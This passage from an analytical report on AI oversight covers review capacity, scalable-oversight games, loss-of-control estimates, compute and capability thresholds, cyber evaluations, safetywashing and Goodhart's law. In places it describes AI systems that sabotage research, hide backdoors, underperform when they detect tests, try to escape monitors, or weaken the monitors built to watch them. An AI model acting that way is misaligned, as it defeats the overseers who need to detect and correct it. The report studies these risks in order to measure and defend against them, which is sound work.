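where $c$ is the share they examine and $d$ is the chance that they recognise a harmful change when they see one. With $c$ at 5% and $d$ at 90%, they catch 4.5%. If 20 of the day's changes are harmful, that is about one a day.

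Raising $c$ can lower $d$. Ten reviewers working eight hours can spend almost ten minutes on each of 500 changes, or 29 seconds on each of all 10,000. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes military officers who approved an AI system's targeting outputs after as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mainly confirming a demographic characteristic. These outputs would count as reviewed, although the officers neither examined nor understood how the system had classified its targets.

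Coding agents make this problem worse because their output often has no single correct answer to check against. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agents produce intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. Reviewers may also pay less attention when they see a system succeed most of the time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation missed a problem or prompted them wrongly, even though they could have checked. The article also argues, plausibly but with little direct evidence, that reviewers lose their skill once an AI system does the work that kept them in practice.

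Google DeepMind relied on human review in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company assumed, without demonstrating it, that AI systems inside the company would get at least as much effective oversight as human employees do. The external reviewers thought that review capacity was unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output, and that growing trust would reduce scrutiny.

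A company can estimate $d$ by planting harmful changes and counting how many its reviewers catch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this kind, in which an AI system follows instructions to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's environment. The paper also distinguishes the oversight a company is capable of from the oversight it achieves, since a company able to review 500 changes may review 100 to save money. It focuses on the *oversight gap*, which is the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. The gap can grow while the review ratio stays the same, for example if the agents start to make more errors.

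Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the gap by recording how often AI-generated work is defective at each level of review. If closely reviewed changes are defective as often as unreviewed ones, the reviews may be achieving very little. But the comparison would mislead if the company sent its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers.

Reviewers also need the power to act in time. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and remedies them afterwards or sets policy. Even a perfect reviewer who sees changes only after they go live cannot stop one from deleting a database. Prevention requires a control, such as holding each change until someone approves it. That person must also understand the system well enough to detect a failure and be free to refuse. Otherwise,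 Manheim and Homewood warn, the human provides only "a veneer of human oversight".

Some machines are safe without human review. A fuel-injector pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build strict limits into it. A high ratio of review to output is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

### Overseers weaker than the system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measure how an overseer's chance of success depends on its skill relative to the system's. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model receives two Elo scores per game, one for each role. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the difference between two scores predicts who will win. A Guard with score $E_G$ beats a Houdini with score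 $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

If the Guard is 400 points behind, its chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9%, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against it by ten. Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so the ratio of the scores is meaningless. Adding 1,000 points to every score would change the ratio without changing any prediction.

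A model's score in a particular game can differ from its general capability. For general capability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They assume that the game score $E$ depends on the general score $g$ as follows:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \leq g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \geq g_2 \end{cases}$$

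Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game properly, so small gains in general ability don't help. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points in the game. Above $g_2$, the model already plays as well as the game allows.

They tested this predicted curve on a simple game in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. Models wrote programs to play it. The scores broadly followed the curve, with some deviations among the weaker models, and levelled off once models had found the best strategy, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of five tokens.

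Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify a secret opponent by discussion and voting.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge acting as the Guard chooses between them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
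- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a narrator decides what happens.

### Chains of overseers

A weak but trusted overseer might be able to supervise a much stronger system through a chain of intermediate ones. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the chain's chance of success by multiplying together the chances for each step.

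Suppose each general point adds one point to both scores in a game, and a Guard has an advantage of $A$ points over a Houdini of equal general ability. If $n$ equal steps bridge a general gap of $D$, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

The table applies this formula to a general gap of 400 points:

| Guard's advantage at equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
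|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

If the task gives the overseer, called the Guard, no advantage, adding intermediate overseers only adds more chances to fail. They can help when the task favours the Guard, because each one faces an opponent only slightly more capable than itself. The same gap in general capability can therefore make oversight almost useless or fairly reliable, depending on the task.

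Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the curves they had fitted to the four games. The last column gives the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Nested success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both scores rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The Guard's score rises, the Houdini's stays flat | 51.7% |
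| Backdoor Code | Both scores rise, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard's score rises, the Houdini's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a random player would almost never win, so the success rates can't be compared without a baseline for each game.

The Wargames result shows that a favourable trend is not enough. The Guard's score rises with general ability while the Houdini's barely does, yet oversight succeeds at best 9.4% of the time. Using a single step was one of the options, so the first Guard's chance against the target system was at most 9.4%. This puts it nearly 400 points behind in the game itself, and adding intermediate overseers could not close that gap.

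In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder for the Guards to detect. The Houdini's advantage might therefore stop growing once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor.

These percentages are extrapolations, because the models' general scores ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. The calculation assumes that neither player's score levels off and that failures at different steps are independent. It also assumes that a system which passes one step can be trusted to supervise the next, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can certify a supervisor as general as the system it judges.

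Within each game, the Guard needs a lead of about 800 points for a 99% chance of success in one step. But an evaluator who knows only the models' general scores cannot tell whether the Guard has that lead, so no single gap in general capability is safe for every task.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues propose using more realistic versions of these games to estimate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. They call this probability the *Compton constant*, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped develop the atomic bomb. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) recounts that the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower.

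Sources disagree about the estimated probability that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, while Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million, which is 90 times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, denied that there had ever been such a probability, because igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". A 1946 report had compared the energy that nuclear reactions in the air would release with the energy the air would lose, and found that the losses were always greater. That comparison comes close to the kind of ratio people want for AI, and it was convincing because physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate both quantities.

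If the four games represented real oversight, the Compton constant at a gap of 400 points would be between 48% and 91%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the study of these games, calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. He wants the companies building such systems to do the calculation themselves.

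Nobody has the information a trustworthy calculation would need. The fitted curves would have to describe real oversight, not games, at capability levels beyond any tested. An evaluator would also need to know the capability gap between the system and its first overseer, and whether a failure at one step makes failures at other steps more likely. The Houdini is told to misbehave in the games, so the results estimate its chance of success if it tries. To get the overall probability of losing control, an evaluator would also need the chance that a real system tries.

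Time matters as well. If oversight has to succeed repeatedly at intervals of $\tau$, and each attempt fails with probability $p$, the time until the chance of keeping control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

For a 1% risk every month, this *control half-life* is 69 months, or less than six years. So a company that announced a Compton constant of 1% would also have to say how often it takes that risk.

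### Safety tax functions

Some people avoid measuring skill by asking that a fixed share of spending go to safety. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the need for safety work grows. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) represents this need as a curve, $S(C)$, which gives the level of safety required to avert the danger at capability level $C$. He measures safety and capability by the total money or labour invested in each, so that their ratio has a clear meaning.

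For some problems the curve flattens because people can keep using the same solution. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than they first had in mind. In computer security the curve keeps rising because advances in technology create new ways to attack. Many problems combine the two, with a major solution followed by a smaller but permanent effort.

A fixed ratio $r$ is sufficient if

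$$S(C) \leq rC$$

at every capability level the technology reaches. A curve that flattens eventually satisfies this for any positive $r$, because $C$ keeps growing while $S$ does not. A curve that rises in proportion to $C$ satisfies it if $r$ is large enough. If the need keeps growing faster than $C$, every fixed ratio eventually fails.

Even if the curve eventually flattens, a fixed ratio can be too low along the way. Suppose a developer needs to have spent $2 million on safety by the time it has spent $100 million on capability. At $1 billion it needs $300 million, because nobody has found a lasting solution yet, and at $100 billion it needs $1 billion. The required ratio is 2%, then 30%, then 1%. A developer that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability is safe at the beginning and the end but not in the middle. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to have a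 peak like this, since weak versions need little protection and mature ones need no more research into how to make them safe. For AI, he thinks people may have little idea how hard the problem is, which makes it difficult to say what ratio would cover the peak.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures how the effort needed for safety grows in existing models. The effort needed to keep a given risk below a fixed level takes the form $aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ stands for capability and is in practice the number of parameters. If the safety budget grows in proportion to $N$, a large enough fixed ratio works when $\alpha$ is at most 1. The results come from two experiments, one on text classifiers and one on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters:

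| Risk | Measured exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 |
| False answers | −0.05 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | 0.89, too uncertain to classify |

An exponent of 0.60 means that a classifier ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive training to keep the success rate of attacks below 10%. This gives some support to a fixed ratio, but the exponents for false answers and risky dispositions rose towards 1 among the larger models, and Canale draws no conclusion about frontier systems. Another test used a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Training removed it with 128 to 256 examples when the trainers knew the trigger, but when they did not, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. The effort needed therefore depends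 heavily on whether overseers know what to look for.

Canale also proves that, in the long run, the fastest-growing of the risks that developers correct determines whether a fixed ratio is enough. Suppose one risk requires effort of $10N^{0.5}$ and another $0.01N^{1.5}$, with the smallest model at $N = 1$. The total effort per unit of capability falls from 10 at $N = 1$ to 1.1 at $N = 100$, but it is 1.1 again at $N = 10{,}000$ and 10 again at $N = 1{,}000{,}000$. A researcher who measured only the models at 1 and 100 would estimate an exponent of 0.52 and conclude that safety required less effort per unit of capability as models grew. The measured effort would also not reflect risks that nobody has detected.

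An overall ratio also doesn't show where the effort goes. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* suggests reserving expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If all tasks cost the same, and safety measures that cost ten times as much as a task apply to only 1% of them, those measures add 10% to the total cost. Spreading the same 10% over every task would give very different protection. Concentrating the money seems sensible if developers can identify the dangerous tasks in advance, but spending it on the wrong 1% would produce the same ratio.

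### AI assistance for overseers

The most promising way to keep oversight level with capability is to let overseers use AI too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI auditors could be cheap enough to check every decision an AI system makes, rather than a sample, and pass suspicious cases to people. Suppose an auditor reads all 10,000 of the day's changes. It flags half of the 20 harmful ones and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. That makes about 510 changes, roughly as many as the human reviewers can examine. If they recognise 90% of the harmful changes they see, they catch about nine a day, compared with about one if they read a random sample of the same size, even though the auditor misses half of the harmful changes.

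Chan and colleagues give further reasons for optimism. AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept. Automating routine work could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and more capable systems may make fewer errors. They draw an analogy to higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Engels and colleagues' Debate results partly support this view, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not.

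AI assistance may fail to keep up if the auditor shares the agent's blind spots, because a flaw it can't recognise never reaches a human, even if the auditor reads every change. False alarms could also overwhelm reviewers. If the agents made 100,000 changes a day, an auditor that flagged 5% of harmless changes would send about 5,000 to reviewers who can examine 500. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also warn that AI systems may help build the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. An agent that wanted to avoid scrutiny could then weaken the monitors.

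Oversight can also get worse without any change in the number of reviewers, their skill or the safety budget. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and identified more than twenty ways this could happen. They define oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties, a weaker aim than making oversight robust enough to train superhuman systems. Current methods largely work, but they depend on features of today's models that may not last. The most informative of these is the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons step by step. If developers switched to models that reason in hidden internal states, a reviewer could read as many transcripts as before but learn much less from them.

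Taylor and colleagues conclude that oversight is likely to degrade unless developers intervene, and that newer techniques, such as examining a model's internal activity, are not yet mature enough to compensate. They base this judgement on interviews, literature and UK AISI's own analysis, and it covers the period before AI fully automates AI research. UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties on which oversight depends, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. The experts disagreed about whether developers could still prevent harm by monitoring only a system's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones.

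## Can a compute limit, capability score or safety benchmark stand in for safety?

A company could manage with weak overseers if its system were unable to do serious damage. That inability would be enough to make the system safe, whatever its aims or its users' aims. Regulators and companies look for it with limits on training compute and with capability tests, where a low result is reassuring. A high score on a safety benchmark is supposed to be reassuring, but if the benchmark partly measures capability, a high score may also mean that the system can do more damage.

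### What an inability argument has to show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for inability arguments in November 2024, using offensive cyber capabilities as its case. Such an argument needs two premises: that every route to the harm requires a certain task, and that nobody can get the system to do that task. For example, if a coding agent could steal a bank's records only by breaking into the bank's network, and nobody can get it to break in, then it cannot steal the records.

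METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, describes how much work it takes to establish the second premise. Testers must try as hard as a criminal with the model's weights and code. They train the model further on the task, even if it is harmful, look for the best prompts, run several copies together and connect any tool that might help. If the model fails a few ordinary attempts, testers have learned only that it did not succeed with that set-up.

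The premise also has to cover everything people do with the system later. A customer may connect a tool that did not exist during testing, and a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Another system may supply a skill the model lacks, as with the two agents that could leak a customer database only by working together. A model that detects a test may perform below its ability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, but that is less of a worry here. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error leads testers to refuse clearance rather than grant it wrongly.

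An easy test is more useful than a realistic one for granting a clearance, because an agent that cannot break into a small, badly defended network almost certainly cannot break into a bank. If the agent does break into the small network, it might still fail at the bank, but the test no longer provides evidence that it can't succeed there.

METR's draft includes a low-effort version of the argument for weak models. The developer considers a model safe from catastrophic risk if it scores below a set limit on every listed benchmark, where the limits are conservatively below the best results of early 2024. The model must also have had no special training on chemical or biological data, since a specialised model could score poorly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous in biology. This seems reasonable for a model much weaker than ones that millions of people already use. It doesn't work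 for the strongest models, because there is no better-tested model of equal ability to compare them with.

The argument may stop holding as capability grows. METR's draft therefore requires a new evaluation for any model with at least four times the *effective compute* (compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested, and also every six months, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. Once a model can do the task, the developer needs a different argument, for instance that safeguards would stop the model or that it would not try.

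### Training compute in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against attackers and report serious incidents.

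Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, a developer that trains a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If the developer's yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Both laws use compute to screen models, not to prove them safe. An EU developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California exempts smaller models from these duties but does not declare them safe.

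The best reason to use compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below both thresholds. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, it needs $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. No capability test can give an answer this early, and a developer can't lower the figure by having the model hide its abilities.

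The link between compute and danger is much weaker. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model trained with just under $10^{25}$ operations can do what once took $8 \times 10^{25}$, so a regulator would have to divide the threshold by eight to keep it at the same capability. Both laws provide for reviews of their thresholds, but someone has to measure capability to know how far to move them. A compute limit could still support an inability claim for general-purpose models if it were far below the thresholds in force, but it would then exempt only models that few people worry about.

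### Compute at the time of use

A limit on training compute does not restrict how much compute a model uses after training, when it can work on a task for longer or make more attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of this additional compute by giving agents increasingly large token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some.

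A small compute budget lowers scores on the hardest tasks first, because the compute an agent needs grows roughly with the time a skilled person would take. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete it.

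If a model's score is still rising when the compute budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and clearing it as safe requires an upper bound. Scores do level off in some fields, as they did for every model on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark. AISI thinks extra compute helps most in tasks where an agent can check its own work, including hacking.

How long a safety clearance lasts can depend on the token budget used in testing. AISI measures cyber ability by a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, shortened this to 4.7 months in February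 2026, and new models then exceeded that trend too.

Suppose a regulator considers a horizon of 16 hours dangerous. Starting from 2 hours, the frontier has to double three times to get there:

| Token budget | Horizon now | Assumed doubling time | Time until 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 8 months | 24 months |
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 4.7 months | Less than 1 month |

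The last row is still optimistic, because AISI found that the recent trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A clearance should be based on the largest token budget an attacker could afford. That budget grows as tokens get cheaper, so a clearance can expire even if nobody changes the model.

### One model, many scores

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much else depends on the set-up. In this benchmark, a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark reports results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

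| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. More reasoning effort did not always raise the score. In the standard set-up, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, and its best adapted score came below the maximum setting. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, so a spending limit that allowed the standard run would also have allowed the adapted one.

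The choice of set-up can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, below the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claimed Sol scored higher than Opus 5 when run with its reasoning preserved. ARC Prize defended the standard set-up as the fair way to compare models. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but a safety evaluator wants to know the most that anyone could get from the model, and so should use whichever set-up gives the highest score.

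A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November 2026 with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A rule that required extra safeguards above 80% would have applied to the model only if it was tested with the adapted set-up. Eight months earlier, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), frontier models scored under 1%. Part of that rise comes from the change of set-up, but OpenAI's models also rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September with the standard set-up.

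ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, and ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Regulators who base a capability threshold on such a score could see it go from unreachable to useless between two annual reviews.

### A clearance issued in spring

The ability to carry out cyberattacks is dangerous in itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A regulator could reasonably have concluded that no available model could break into a well-defended network by itself.

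AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

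| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The reasoning behind the rule of three also works for successes. Twelve successes in twelve attempts support, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. AISI had spent five months designing and building the range, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

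The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a set-up error gave the models extra initial access. The result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, or that the model would get past an alert security team. But these models no longer fail even AISI's hardest range, so the ranges no longer provide evidence that they are incapable of such attacks.

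Whether a clearance from April still holds depends on what it covered. A finding that Claude Mythos Preview could not break into a network like Zero Energy may still be true. The same finding about frontier models in general had probably become false by early September, when GPT-6 Astra entered ARC Prize's results. AISI's report came three months later, and a bank that had relied on the broader finding would have been exposed in the meantime, even though its own network and AI systems had not changed. Under METR's six-month rule, a new evaluation would have been due in October.

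A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold, and strengthened its safeguards and security for that reason. This was more sensible than requiring proof of danger before acting. AISI's results support the view that both Astra models meet the threshold, so the case for their safety now depends on safeguards.

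Safeguards are harder to maintain on models that anyone can download and modify. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027. AISI cautions that the comparison does not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

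### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A safety benchmark might avoid these problems by measuring how a model behaves instead of what it can do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the two were related in the models of the time. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They found the first *principal component*, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so one number captured most of the differences between models. Scores on this component ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

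For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by this capability score, and by training compute where they could estimate it. Two benchmarks that developers used to measure alignment gave these correlations:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
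| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench was more closely correlated with general capability than two capability tests typically were with each other. A company could raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Engels and colleagues later used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general capability in the oversight games, so researchers have used the same ratings to measure both alignment and capability.

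The Arena correlation of 62% is uncertain because it comes from only 26 models. Its 95% range is roughly 30% to 80%, and the bottom of that range is below the 40% that Ren and colleagues count as low. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so the effective sample is even smaller. The MT-Bench result is more certain because its whole range is above 50%.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful for safety. A more capable agent may delete fewer databases by accident, for example, and that reduction matters whatever its cause. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems have fewer accidents but can do more harm when misused. They also warn that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. A developer can use their method to learn whether a score measures something separate from capability, but not whether it measures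 safety.

An inability argument certifies a system as safe if its capability is low enough, while a benchmark such as MT-Bench would certify one if its score is high enough. If the benchmark mostly follows capability, the systems that pass it most easily are those too capable for the inability argument to apply, and systems pass by a wider margin as their potential for harm grows.

These figures describe chatbots from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would follow capability. Newer safety tests may behave differently. On MASK, for example, Grok 4.1 was more dishonest than the older Grok 4. Developers would have to measure the correlation again for each test and each generation of models, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

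### One angle for the alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses when its developers make it safer. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, reduces the trade-off to one angle. Young treats the lists of numbers inside a language model as points in space, and assumes that moving a point in one direction makes the model safer and that moving it in another makes it better at some skill. The angle between the two directions is $\alpha$. If training can move the point by a distance of at most $B$, and the skill has to change by $\Delta_C$, the greatest possible gain in safety is

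$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 90 degrees, the developer can use the whole budget for safety without affecting the skill. At other angles, keeping the skill unchanged ($\Delta_C = 0$) leaves a safety gain of $B\sin\alpha$. Young defines the tax rate for a single skill as $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$, so this gain equals $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

The formula is correct under its assumptions, but the tax rate leaves out something important. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, and the sign determines whether safety and skill rise together or compete:

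| Angle | Tax rate $\tau$ | Safety gain with skill unchanged | Change in skill at the greatest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | $+B$ |
| 60° | 0.25 | $0.87B$ | $+0.5B$ |
| 90° | 0 | $B$ | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | $0.87B$ | $-0.5B$ |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | $-B$ |

In the formula, safety and capability improve together when the angle is near 0 degrees and conflict when it is 180 degrees. But Young describes an angle near 0 degrees as the hard case, in which nearly every gain in safety reduces capability. The angle shows which case applies, so a developer should report it instead of the tax rate.

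Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. If a model fits many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions $d$, some of them will overlap by accident. With $m'$ unrelated skills, this adds about $m'/d$ to the tax rate. For 40 skills and 4,000 dimensions, it adds 0.01, and doubling the dimensions halves that amount. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain at every size. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink in larger models, and the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing to level off, because the same knowledge makes a model both useful and dangerous in those two areas.

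The paper contains no experiments but proposes tests. Researchers could measure the directions before safety training, predict which skills will suffer most, and then check the prediction. They could also track the tax on one skill across models of different sizes. Young notes that some earlier results fit the theory, such as a training method that kept most capability losses below 1%, but rightly doesn't count them as evidence because they would fit many other theories too.

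Even if the predictions succeed, the angle will only measure how much safety training weakens a model's other skills, not how safe the model is. The theory covers small changes and average behaviour, so it does not apply to an attacker who searches for the worst input. It also relies on researchers to choose the safety direction. Suppose they choose the direction that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and find it at 90 degrees to every skill they test. Developers could then increase refusals without weakening those skills, but a coding agent that refuses every dangerous request can still delete a customer database by mistake.

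## What happens to a measure when systems are trained to score well on it?

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies when developers train a model to raise its score, or build many versions and keep the one that scores highest.

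Some measures stay useful however hard people select on them, so Goodhart's law is too strong as a general statement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether a measure stays useful depends largely on how common very large errors are.

### Selecting for errors

Let $G$ be the goal, $M$ the measure and $\xi$ the error, so that

$$M = G + \xi.$$

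Suppose a company builds many versions of its coding agent. Their true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the company's test adds an independent error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.89. A version can score highly because it is good or because the error favours it, and the top scorers usually benefit from both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a version that scores $m$, which in this example is

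$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)} = 0.8\,m.$$

A version that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6. At a score of 5, the expected error is 1. The test overstates quality by a larger amount as scores rise, but a higher score still means a better agent on average, and the company can correct for the overstatement by multiplying the score by 0.8.

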